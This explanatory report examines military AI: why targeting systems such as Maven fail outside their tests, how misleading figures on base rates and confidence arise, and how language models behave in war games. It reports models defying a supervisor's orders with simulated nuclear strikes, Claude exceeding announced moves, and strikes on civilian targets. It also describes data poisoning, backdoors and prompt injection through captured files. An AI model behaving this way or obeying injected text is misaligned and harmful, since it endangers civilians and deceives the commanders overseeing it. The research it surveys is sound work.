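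Human judgement is partly opaque too. Wood and Rebera argue that even good judgement cannot be fully written down as rules, because an experienced officer can notice that something matters without being able to say why. They see this as a reason to rely on people. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing. Some officers would see his bathing as a reason not to shoot, even if the law allowed it.

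Wood and Rebera propose applying the same kind of judgement to the software. An officer can get to know an opaque system much as a handler does a dog, by learning what it does well and recognising the signs that it is in a situation it can't handle. The default should still be not to use it. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up, and would use an opaque system when a commander's judgement would otherwise run out. For example, a commander facing attacks on several fronts, with no spare staff and no simpler software that could help enough, might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think carefully about everything else. She should also limit where and for how long it operates.

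This seems sensible for missile defence, but an exhausted commander may be a poor judge of how exhausted she is. Wood and Rebera partly accept this, and would have superiors withhold such systems from people who cannot assess their own limits. Another difficulty is that a handler learns from seeing the dog get things wrong, while an officer who approves strikes on suspected militants may never find out which of the dead were civilians. Without that knowledge, long experience with the software could make the officer more confident but no more skilled.

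London's argument has a similar limit, because a doctor usually learns whether the patient recovered. In war, it applies best to systems such as missile defence, where engineers can fire test missiles and count the misses. It also applies fairly well to tanks, since an army can often inspect the wreck or take a second image. For suspected membership of an armed group, there may be no reliable answer to compare the software's output with. The 90 percent figure reported for Lavender depends on the army's own view of who was a militant. According to Rehak, Lavender was trained with positive-unlabelled learning, which uses examples of known members and leaves everyone else unlabelled. The training data would therefore contain no confirmed civilians for counting false alarms.

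The army's records may not help people check the software either. TRT Haber reports that when the army killed someone the software had flagged, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, the records would count every mistaken killing as a success and show no errors, however many civilians the software flagged.

An army that wanted to rely on accuracy would have to investigate a random sample of its strikes, including those it believed were correct. If it investigated 300 and found no mistakes, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the strikes in that campaign were wrong. That sample is smaller than one day's targets in the war with Iran, at the rate officials gave.

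## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in war?

Relying on a system's record instead of the reasons for its decisions works only if the record predicts how the system will perform in battle, and often it does not. Engineers test a model on the images they have, but the images it receives in war are different, and some come from an enemy trying to fool it.

### When the battlefield looks different

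Training reinforces any pattern that yields the right label on the training images. If nearly every tank in those images stands on pale sand, a dark shape on a pale background is good evidence of a tank, and the network will come to depend on it. That cue is useless in a green field. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers use to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use.

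War produces such differences all the time. Camouflage breaks up a vehicle's outline, while snow covers the vehicle and changes the ground around it. An army may receive a new type of launcher or weld extra armour onto its old tanks. Changing the sensor can also cause a shift, even when nothing on the ground has changed, because a missile looks different from the side than from overhead.

An ordinary test will not reveal the problem. Engineers usually train the model on most of a collection of images and test it on the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its training images. But if every image came from drones over the same desert, the test images contain the same sand as the training images, and a model that relies on the sand will pass.

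Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a failure like this in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". This is one officer's rounded figure for an experimental system, and it is five years old. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure.

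Maven had the same trouble in real operations. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, drew on hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book on the project. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, their success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms struggled with snow and failed to recognise Russian tanks. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

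The scores then recovered after contractors retrained the algorithms on satellite images that US forces had collected of Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, and it passed on 267 on its busiest day. An army can therefore repair a model that fails in a new place if it can get new images and has time to retrain the model on them.

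Time is shortest at the start of a war, when the model is also least adapted to the place and the enemy. The first day's strikes on Iran may have been less dangerous than this suggests, because fixed bases hardly change their appearance and American satellites could photograph them for years beforehand. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting suits large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. He said it captures fewer than half of the targets on his own front because they are all camouflaged.

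More recent evidence from the Pacific is mixed. In 2023 the Maven team began collecting images of Chinese ships on a large scale, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, one splash of sea water can interrupt the tracking. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson says that target recognition on board the drones has not yet succeeded, partly because the algorithms arrive late and engineers find it hard to fit them to many different types of drone.

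### How accurate is Maven?

The most recent public figures for Maven date from 2024. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, the software identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine. Military Times reports that Maven's accuracy dropped below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

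Vision models have probably improved since then, and Maven's may have too. But the figures predate the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks points out that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed. Much of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from one reporter's work.

The numbers are hard to interpret even for 2024. "Accuracy" could mean the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its labels that were right, and these can differ widely. Fog and snow hinder people too, so a fair comparison would include the analysts' score in bad weather. Maven's developers struggled to compare the software with people from the start because they had no measurements of human performance. They also argued that the comparison was unfair to the software, which can search far more ground than a person can and pass on what it finds for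 someone to check.

Analysts who are right 84 percent of the time are still wrong about one time in six. During the American withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed that the civilians would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone video sooner, but nobody can check that claim.

Early reports on Maven appear inconsistent but could all be true, because software can find most of the things it looks for and still raise mostly false alarms. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week after its combat trials began. Kraus reports that special forces in Somalia first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that even after it had begun to help them,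 more than half of its detections were wrong. During one raid, though, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles in an area and 100 of them are missile launchers. The software detects 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

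90 / (90 + 495) = 0.154,

or about 15 percent. The software is nevertheless right about 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy.

Launchers are rare in the field, but a test often contains many more of them because engineers want enough examples. The table compares the same software in a test where half the vehicles are launchers, in the field, and in a field where the false-alarm rate is twice as high because civilian trucks there look more like launchers than the test trucks did.

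| | Test | Field | Field, with twice the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| True alarms | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 50 | 495 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 15% | 8% |

Only the mix of vehicles changed between the test and the first field case; the images and software were no worse. When the false-alarm rate then doubles, overall accuracy falls only from 95 to 90 percent, but the share of alarms that are correct falls by almost half.

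For nine in ten alarms to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 other vehicles. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example.

The software is still useful for searching. It reduces the number of vehicles analysts have to look at from 10,000 to 585, though it misses ten launchers. It becomes dangerous when people treat an alarm as an identification. Suppose reviewers recognise every real launcher and catch 80 percent of the false alarms. They approve 90 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so more than half of the approved targets are wrong, even though the reviewers judged most of the 585 vehicles correctly. Kraus quotes an officer who described how rapidly he agreed with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

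The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on where an army uses the software. Inside a missile base, half the vehicles may well be launchers, as in the test, so nearly all alarms would be right, but on a busy motorway almost none would be. Manson describes a similar argument among American planners about a war in the Pacific. The planners would accept algorithms that can tell that something is there but not which ship it is, once commercial ships have had time to leave that section of sea. The arithmetic supports this as long as the civilian ships really have left, but it doesn't justify using the same software near a port or in a city.

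### Confidence that does not match results

A confidence score for each label could help officers tell real alarms from false ones, provided the score is accurate. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels it gives with 90 percent confidence are right, and about 60 of every 100 it gives with 60 percent confidence.

In the Air Force trial, the program reported 90 percent confidence but was right only about 25 percent of the time. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and found this more worrying than the low accuracy. An officer can work with a model that is right a quarter of the time if it reports 25 percent confidence, because the officer then knows to look for other evidence. An officer who sees 90 percent confidence is less likely to look for that evidence and catch the mistake.

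A model that is well calibrated in a test may not be well calibrated in a different environment. Suppose a model assigns 90 percent confidence to every label, and the test contains 900 desert images and 100 snowy ones. It labels 855 of the desert images correctly (95 percent) and 45 of the snowy ones (45 percent). That is 900 correct labels out of 1,000, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole. If the army then deploys it somewhere covered in snow, the screen will still show 90 percent confidence, but only 45 percent of the labels will be correct. Testers could have found this problem by reporting the results for snowy images separately, but only because the test included such images.

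### Why the right data are scarce

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied images. A company that builds self-driving cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians and streetlights in every kind of weather. But photographing Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from many angles is much harder, according to the 2021 account of the Air Force trial. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

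Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic data, which are artificial images they generate from real ones. These images can show a known missile against a different sky, but they are less likely to show a type of camouflage that nobody on the developers' side has seen.

A military can have a large archive of data and still struggle to use it for AI. The Maven team started with several years of drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and did not work with the current systems. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers did not secure the right to do so. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that when one service wants to retrain another's model, the two may have labelled their images by different conventions.

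People also have to label the images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled swear words on the images. A series of companies then took over the labelling, with varying success. Manson told The Wire China that the US agency overseeing part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and that there are still problems.

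Wrong labels distort test results as well as training. If labellers mislabelled 5 percent of the test images, a perfect model would score only 95 percent, while a model that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score 100. Labellers may also have no way to find out whether a truck in a town carried soldiers, so the "correct" answer in the test is only the labeller's opinion.

The data is also biased, because armies record what they were already watching. Maven began as a response to China, but its first videos came from places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, because American drones were flying there. Armies tend to have many overhead images and few from other angles, which had no use on the battlefield. The bias matters more when software assesses people. Intelligence services collect most about those they already suspect, so a model's training data may include few harmless people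 who change phones often or drive at night. If Rehak's account of Lavender's training is right, its data included no confirmed civilians.

Correct records can also go out of date. The label "headquarters" on an image becomes false if the staff move out and a family moves in. Improving the vision model won't help, because the error is in the record. Military Times reports that the coordinates for the strike on the school in Minab came from outdated intelligence of this kind.

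### The drone-boat trials of 2025

Autonomous systems have to do more than recognise objects, and the best-documented recent failures had other causes. In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) describes videos of the collision and draws on about a dozen people familiar with the programme.

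Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water and rescued. Manson describes what appears to be the same accident and says the vessel had switched into autonomous mode by mistake. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

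During an exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats shut themselves down because they were not following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The boats were running Lattice, a control program made by the American arms company Anduril. Personnel spent the night towing them ashore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the follow-up report, in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

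A drone boat should arguably go idle when something is wrong, and that is much better than accelerating. In battle, however, a fleet that stops is easier to hit.

Anduril replies that trials exist to find faults. "We do fail … a lot", the company wrote in a statement quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It said its engineers run thousands of tests a year, the failures reported in the press were a tiny part of these, and it had repaired the fault in the boats before testing resumed. A spokesperson told Reuters that failures are a "natural – and intentional" part of testing. The Pentagon similarly described the Navy's tests as part of an iterative approach.

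This is a good reply about the trials. An army learns little from a trial too easy for anything to fail, and what it learns from a boat that capsizes off California may save a crew later. A crash in a trial does not prove that the finished product is dangerous.

The low share of failures is weaker evidence because it depends on the test conditions. Anduril's spokesperson said that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. If no enemy was jamming the drone's signals for most of those hours, a buyer can learn little from them about how it copes with jamming. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, Altius and the company's reconnaissance drone, Ghost, struggled against electronic warfare so intense that many drones there hit their targets only 10 to 15 percent of the time. The company kept engineers in Ukraine, redesigned Ghost, and says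 the new version has since met performance standards there and in American jamming tests.

Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* quotes an investigation that drew on more than a dozen people, including former staff and people working with drones in Ukraine. It found that Anduril's drones did not perform as well as the company's claims of readiness suggested. A redesign after failure in combat shows that the development process works, but also that Ukrainian soldiers did part of the testing.

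Anduril also endorses the view that a system that does 85 percent of the job today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. Much depends on how the system fails in the other 15 percent. Soldiers lose a drone when a reconnaissance drone loses its signal, but targeting software that mistakes civilian trucks for military targets harms civilians.

### When the enemy causes the shift

Unlike snow, an enemy can look for a model's weak points, so even an accurate test may not predict how often the model will fail in war. Suppose a model fails to detect a tank under one paint pattern in a thousand. A test with random patterns would correctly put the failure rate at 0.1 percent. But if the enemy discovers that pattern and uses it on every tank, the failure rate becomes 100 percent.

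Decoys are the oldest form of interference. When an inflatable launcher fools a vision model, the attacker wastes a missile and may kill people who live next to the decoy. Camouflage can endanger civilians less directly. When software starts to miss hidden launchers, its users may lower the alarm threshold to catch more of them. The software then also flags more ordinary trucks, and the false-alarm rate may double, as it did in the table.

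Researchers have long known that small changes to an image, which a person might not notice, can also change how a model labels it. This is easiest when the attacker controls the digital image. It is harder to do reliably on a real vehicle, because distance and light keep changing the picture. The 2021 article on the Air Force trial treats the result as a reminder that an enemy could also mislead a model with false data.

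Before a model is deployed, an enemy could also poison its training data by slipping in misleading examples. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

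Souly and colleagues needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents however much clean text surrounded them. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so its share of poisoned text could be roughly 43 times lower. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a special task.

The study does not show that anyone has poisoned a military system. Its largest model was small by commercial standards, and whether the pattern holds for much larger ones is an open question. It also concerns text, while Maven's detections come from vision models, and an outsider would find it hard to reach their training images. But much of the training data for the language models that armed forces use is public text, which anyone can write.

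Backdoors are particularly hard to detect by testing. If none of a million test questions contains the trigger, the model answers them all normally and passes.

Language models can also be misled by the text they read. They receive their user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, and they don't always distinguish between the two. A model may therefore follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in a captured file or on a web page, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. An analyst who asks for a summary of the file could get one influenced by those instructions.

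Existing defences are partial. Engineers can add altered images with the correct labels to the training data, a technique called adversarial training. This makes those alterations less effective but may do little against alterations nobody thought to include. Developers can also keep records of where their data came from, or prevent a language model from acting on what it reads. Souly and colleagues conclude that defences against poisoning need more research.

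The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a policy against threats to AI systems, including tampering with models, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers. Courtney, who describes that law, recommends that friendly testers routinely attack systems during operational testing and that suppliers provide an inventory of what went into each model. These recommendations suggest that the services do not yet do these things consistently.

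### What a test can establish

A good test supports a limited claim, for example that a particular version of a model wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles under conditions like those of the test. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below the 0.1 percent required in the launcher example, an army would have to run the software on about 3,000 civilian vehicles with no false alarms. Three thousand images of the same car park would not be enough, because the software's errors on them would tend to occur together.

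The images also have to be new to the developer. Courtney cites a Pentagon testing manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. But according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon in practice relies heavily on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models.

The Pentagon's testers are adopting the "assurance case", a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that people can trust a system enough to field it in a specific range of conditions. Specifying the conditions is the most useful part, because it obliges somebody to write down where the evidence stops. An assurance case for deserts would have shown commanders in the Philippines that the evidence did not cover their conditions. According to Courtney, each service still decides for itself how large a sample must be and which attacks the testers must try, and none has to accept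 another's conclusions.

Testing is harder when the model keeps changing. A conventional missile stays much the same for years after its tests. War on the Rocks argues that testing once and then deploying indefinitely is obsolete for language models, which developers update every few months. The same problem affects vision models that contractors retrain during a war. The model in the earlier example labeled 95 percent of desert images and 45 percent of snowy ones correctly. Suppose an update raises the desert figure to 97 percent and lowers the snow figure to 35. On the test of 900 desert and 100 snowy images, the number of correct labels would rise from 900 to 908, so the update would look like an improvement even though it made the model worse on snowy images, where it was already weak.

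A computer can repeat a test on stored images overnight, and reporting the results separately for each terrain and sensor takes little extra work. Collecting new images with reliable labels from the place where the army is about to fight takes longer. A test set also becomes less reliable if developers see their scores on it after every update, because they will end up choosing the versions that do well on those particular images.

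ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy report, classifies brittleness and vulnerability to interference as design problems rather than operator problems, and recommends that the government certify systems before it awards a contract. The government could then discover faults while it can still refuse to buy. Certification might have caught the weakness in the Air Force program if the certifiers had thought to test it with data from a second sensor. It could not have covered Maven's performance against Russian tanks in snow, because the images needed for that test did not exist until the tanks were on the road.

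Some testing therefore has to continue in the field. Software can warn users when new images differ markedly from those in the test. Staff can check a random sample of detections against other sources each week and withdraw the model from a task when its results get worse. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey favours keeping each use narrow enough that operators know roughly what the result should look like. An operator who expects about a dozen launchers in a valley will notice if the software finds 200, but probably won't notice if it finds twelve and five of them are lorries.

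## How do language models behave when asked for military advice?

An operator who knows roughly what a vision model should find may notice its mistakes. A language model's mistakes are harder to notice because people can ask it almost anything, including questions they could not answer themselves. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, give the example of a staff officer who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. Testers can count a vision model's mistakes because it picks from a fixed list of labels, but the officer's question may have no single correct answer, and the next question may be about something else.

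Armed forces are already building tools for this kind of work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models to draft operations plans and test courses of action in simulated battles. The Pentagon planned to introduce it first at its European and Indo-Pacific commands.

A language model's advice also depends on chance. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different advice each time. An updated version of the model may also give different advice from the version an army tested.

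### Eight countries and a nuclear option

Researchers test language models' military advice in games because no one can test it in real wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created a fictional world of eight countries. In each game, one language model played all eight for 14 simulated days. Each country had its own history and aims, and some wanted to overturn the existing order. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the model playing the countries that this was a simulation. They ran ten games for each model in each of three scenarios.

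They scored actions by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. The table gives the results for the neutral scenario, in which no country had attacked another before the game began.

| Model | Violent actions (non-nuclear) | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
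| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell this version as an adviser, but other research suggests safety training is fairly easy to undo.

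The rates of violent and nuclear action are a better measure of danger than the average score, and they differ greatly between models. A model can get a high average score by taking many mild actions, because fifteen acts of posturing score as much as one nuclear strike. GPT-4 never used violence, but it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat because it took many more actions.

Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. The five models it tested are now old, but Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including some trained to reason at length. Some of these models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

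### What fifty words can change

Elbaum and Panter think such findings have caused too much alarm. They reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed only what an ordinary user could change. When they added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word prompt, asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. A request to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28 percent, and a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by 8 percent.

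The experiment also tested a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Reducing it from 1 to almost zero lowered the escalation score by 48 percent. A lower temperature makes unlikely choices rarer. Suppose a model gives a diplomatic protest a probability of 90 percent, a blockade 8 percent and a missile strike 2 percent. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent, which cuts the chance of a strike to about 0.05 percent. This works only if the dangerous option was unlikely to begin with, because if the strike were already the most likely choice, a lower temperature would make the model choose it more often.

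These precautions are useful and easy to apply, but the evidence for them comes from one model and ten games per setting. The de-escalation prompt eliminated nuclear actions, but the unmodified model had taken only about six across all ten games. The countries still became more aggressive as the game went on, and the study did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

If 50 words can more than halve a model's aggression, a different 50 words could presumably increase it, and the person who writes them may not realise. A commander who asks for "decisive options" could get more violent advice than one who asks for "options", and then mistake it for an independent opinion. The country a model plays also affects how aggressive it is. Elbaum and Panter report that a study by Jensen and colleagues put 400 scenarios to seven models, which were most aggressive when they played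 the United States or the United Kingdom.

### Human players escalate too

A model that escalates in a game may still give advice no worse than people's. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the first move, each team advised the president on when US ships could fire and how to use a new AI weapon. In the second, each team planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game.

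GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts on this measure. But the measure gives every action equal weight, so a model could match the experts on minor decisions and differ on whether to open fire. GPT-3.5, the closest match, was also the most confrontational of the three.

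The human teams were often aggressive. Those that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94 percent chance of doing so again in the second, and even those that de-escalated first had a 65 percent chance of acting aggressively in the second. After de-escalating first, GPT-4 had a 73 percent chance of acting aggressively, which is within the margin of error of the human figure, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had a chance of about 85 percent. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

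This is good evidence against the idea that language models are uniquely warlike. It also weakens the claim by Rivera and colleagues, based on earlier war games, that people tend to be more cautious. Still, the models differed from the experts in ways that matter for an adviser. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the researchers instructed them to discuss the options. The results did not differ significantly whether the researchers described all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". A commander who asked such a model for a range of opinions might get the same opinion several times in different words.

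Instructions could also have unexpected effects. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. That could be a defensible reading of that order, but an officer who had added the priorities to calm the crisis would have got the opposite result. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon.

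### Nuclear crises with a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

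Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. This figure appears to count every move at or above tactical use on his scale, including threats of strategic attack, which a model could make without firing anything. Actual use may therefore have been less common. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

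The game's rules encouraged escalation, because whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and the game ended when one side had gained enough. Victory did not depend on how many people died. A human who wanted to win would also have had a reason to use nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, a result Payne calls "somewhat alarming". The rules may explain this too, because a concession tends to give territory away.

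The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone do not explain their behaviour. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played one game for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. If states relied on such systems, a rival that had learned to trust the early signals could badly misjudge the later ones.

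GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne suspects that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He cannot prove this, and because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

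Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His games also didn't compare the models with human players, and the models' choices took effect directly instead of serving as advice. His finding about deadlines is the most likely to matter for real advice. An army might test a model on planning questions with no time limit, find it cautious, and then consult it in a crisis with a deadline. The test would not have covered those conditions, and the army would have a problem similar to using a vision model trained only on desert images in other terrain.

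### Strikes on hospitals and power stations

Military advice can be unlawful even if it doesn't start a wider war. Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to examine which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 games, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each game had six countries and lasted 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a railway station or power plant, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

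| Model | Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.4 |

The targets' names made it plain that they were civilian, so choosing a hospital or a refugee camp was different from a vision model's error about a bus. The models clearly avoided such targets but did not treat them as forbidden. Six countries taking three actions a turn can make as many as 252 choices in a game, and choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 made fewer than four.

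Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. There were no human players for comparison, and no officer or lawyer to reject a proposed strike. A real headquarters would probably reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. A proposal to bomb a power station is more likely to be approved, because it can be lawful, depending on a judgement about civilian harm that a hurried reviewer might leave to the software. The models proposed strikes on dual-use targets, such as power stations, far more often than on civilian ones, and the rate of dual-use strikes did not differ significantly between models. Drinkall therefore argues that it is not enough to test whether a model refuses openly unlawful orders, as some other researchers do.

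He also estimated how many civilians each strike on a civilian or dual-use target would kill, based on three historical attacks on similar targets. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough and useful mainly for comparing parts of a game, but they suggest that a single-question test could miss the worst advice.

Regional bias was weaker than the differences between models. Region had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets, but Gemini-2.5 chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Both Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose more dual-use strikes in Eastern Europe. With only ten games per model in each region, the study could easily have missed smaller biases.

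### Invented details in a target file

Much of the military work that language models do involves summarising reports and helping to assemble the case for a target, as Claude did through Maven in the war with Iran. The main danger in this work is fabrication, often called hallucination, in which a model produces a false statement that its sources do not support.

A War on the Rocks article cites results from HalluLens, a test of how often language models hallucinate. Leading models, which the article does not name, hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. These ranges are too wide to show much about any particular model. The error rate also depends on whether unanswered questions are counted. If a model declines to answer 60 of 100 questions and gets 20 of the other 40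 wrong, its error rate is 20 percent of all questions but 50 percent of those it answered.

Neither figure is a forecast for target files. Software can give a model the relevant reports to work from, which should make it less likely to invent things than if it relied on what it learned in training. But even when the error rate is low, the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the document. Suppose a file contains 20 factual claims, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole file is right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so about one file in three would contain at least one false claim.

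A reader will struggle to find a sentence that a language model has invented in a military file. When a vision model mislabels a bus, an analyst can check the image. An invented sentence about a meeting in the building last Tuesday has no image to check, and it reads like the true sentences around it. It is also likely to be plausible, because a language model produces the kind of text that usually appears in such files. An eight-digit map reference looks more trustworthy than a vague one, but a model can just as easily write the wrong digits. If earlier files were correct, automation bias makes the reader even less likely to notice the error.

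Copying can then make the error look like a fact. If a second model summarises the file for a commander and a third adds the summary to a database, an analyst who searches for confirmation will find three matching documents, all based on the same invention.

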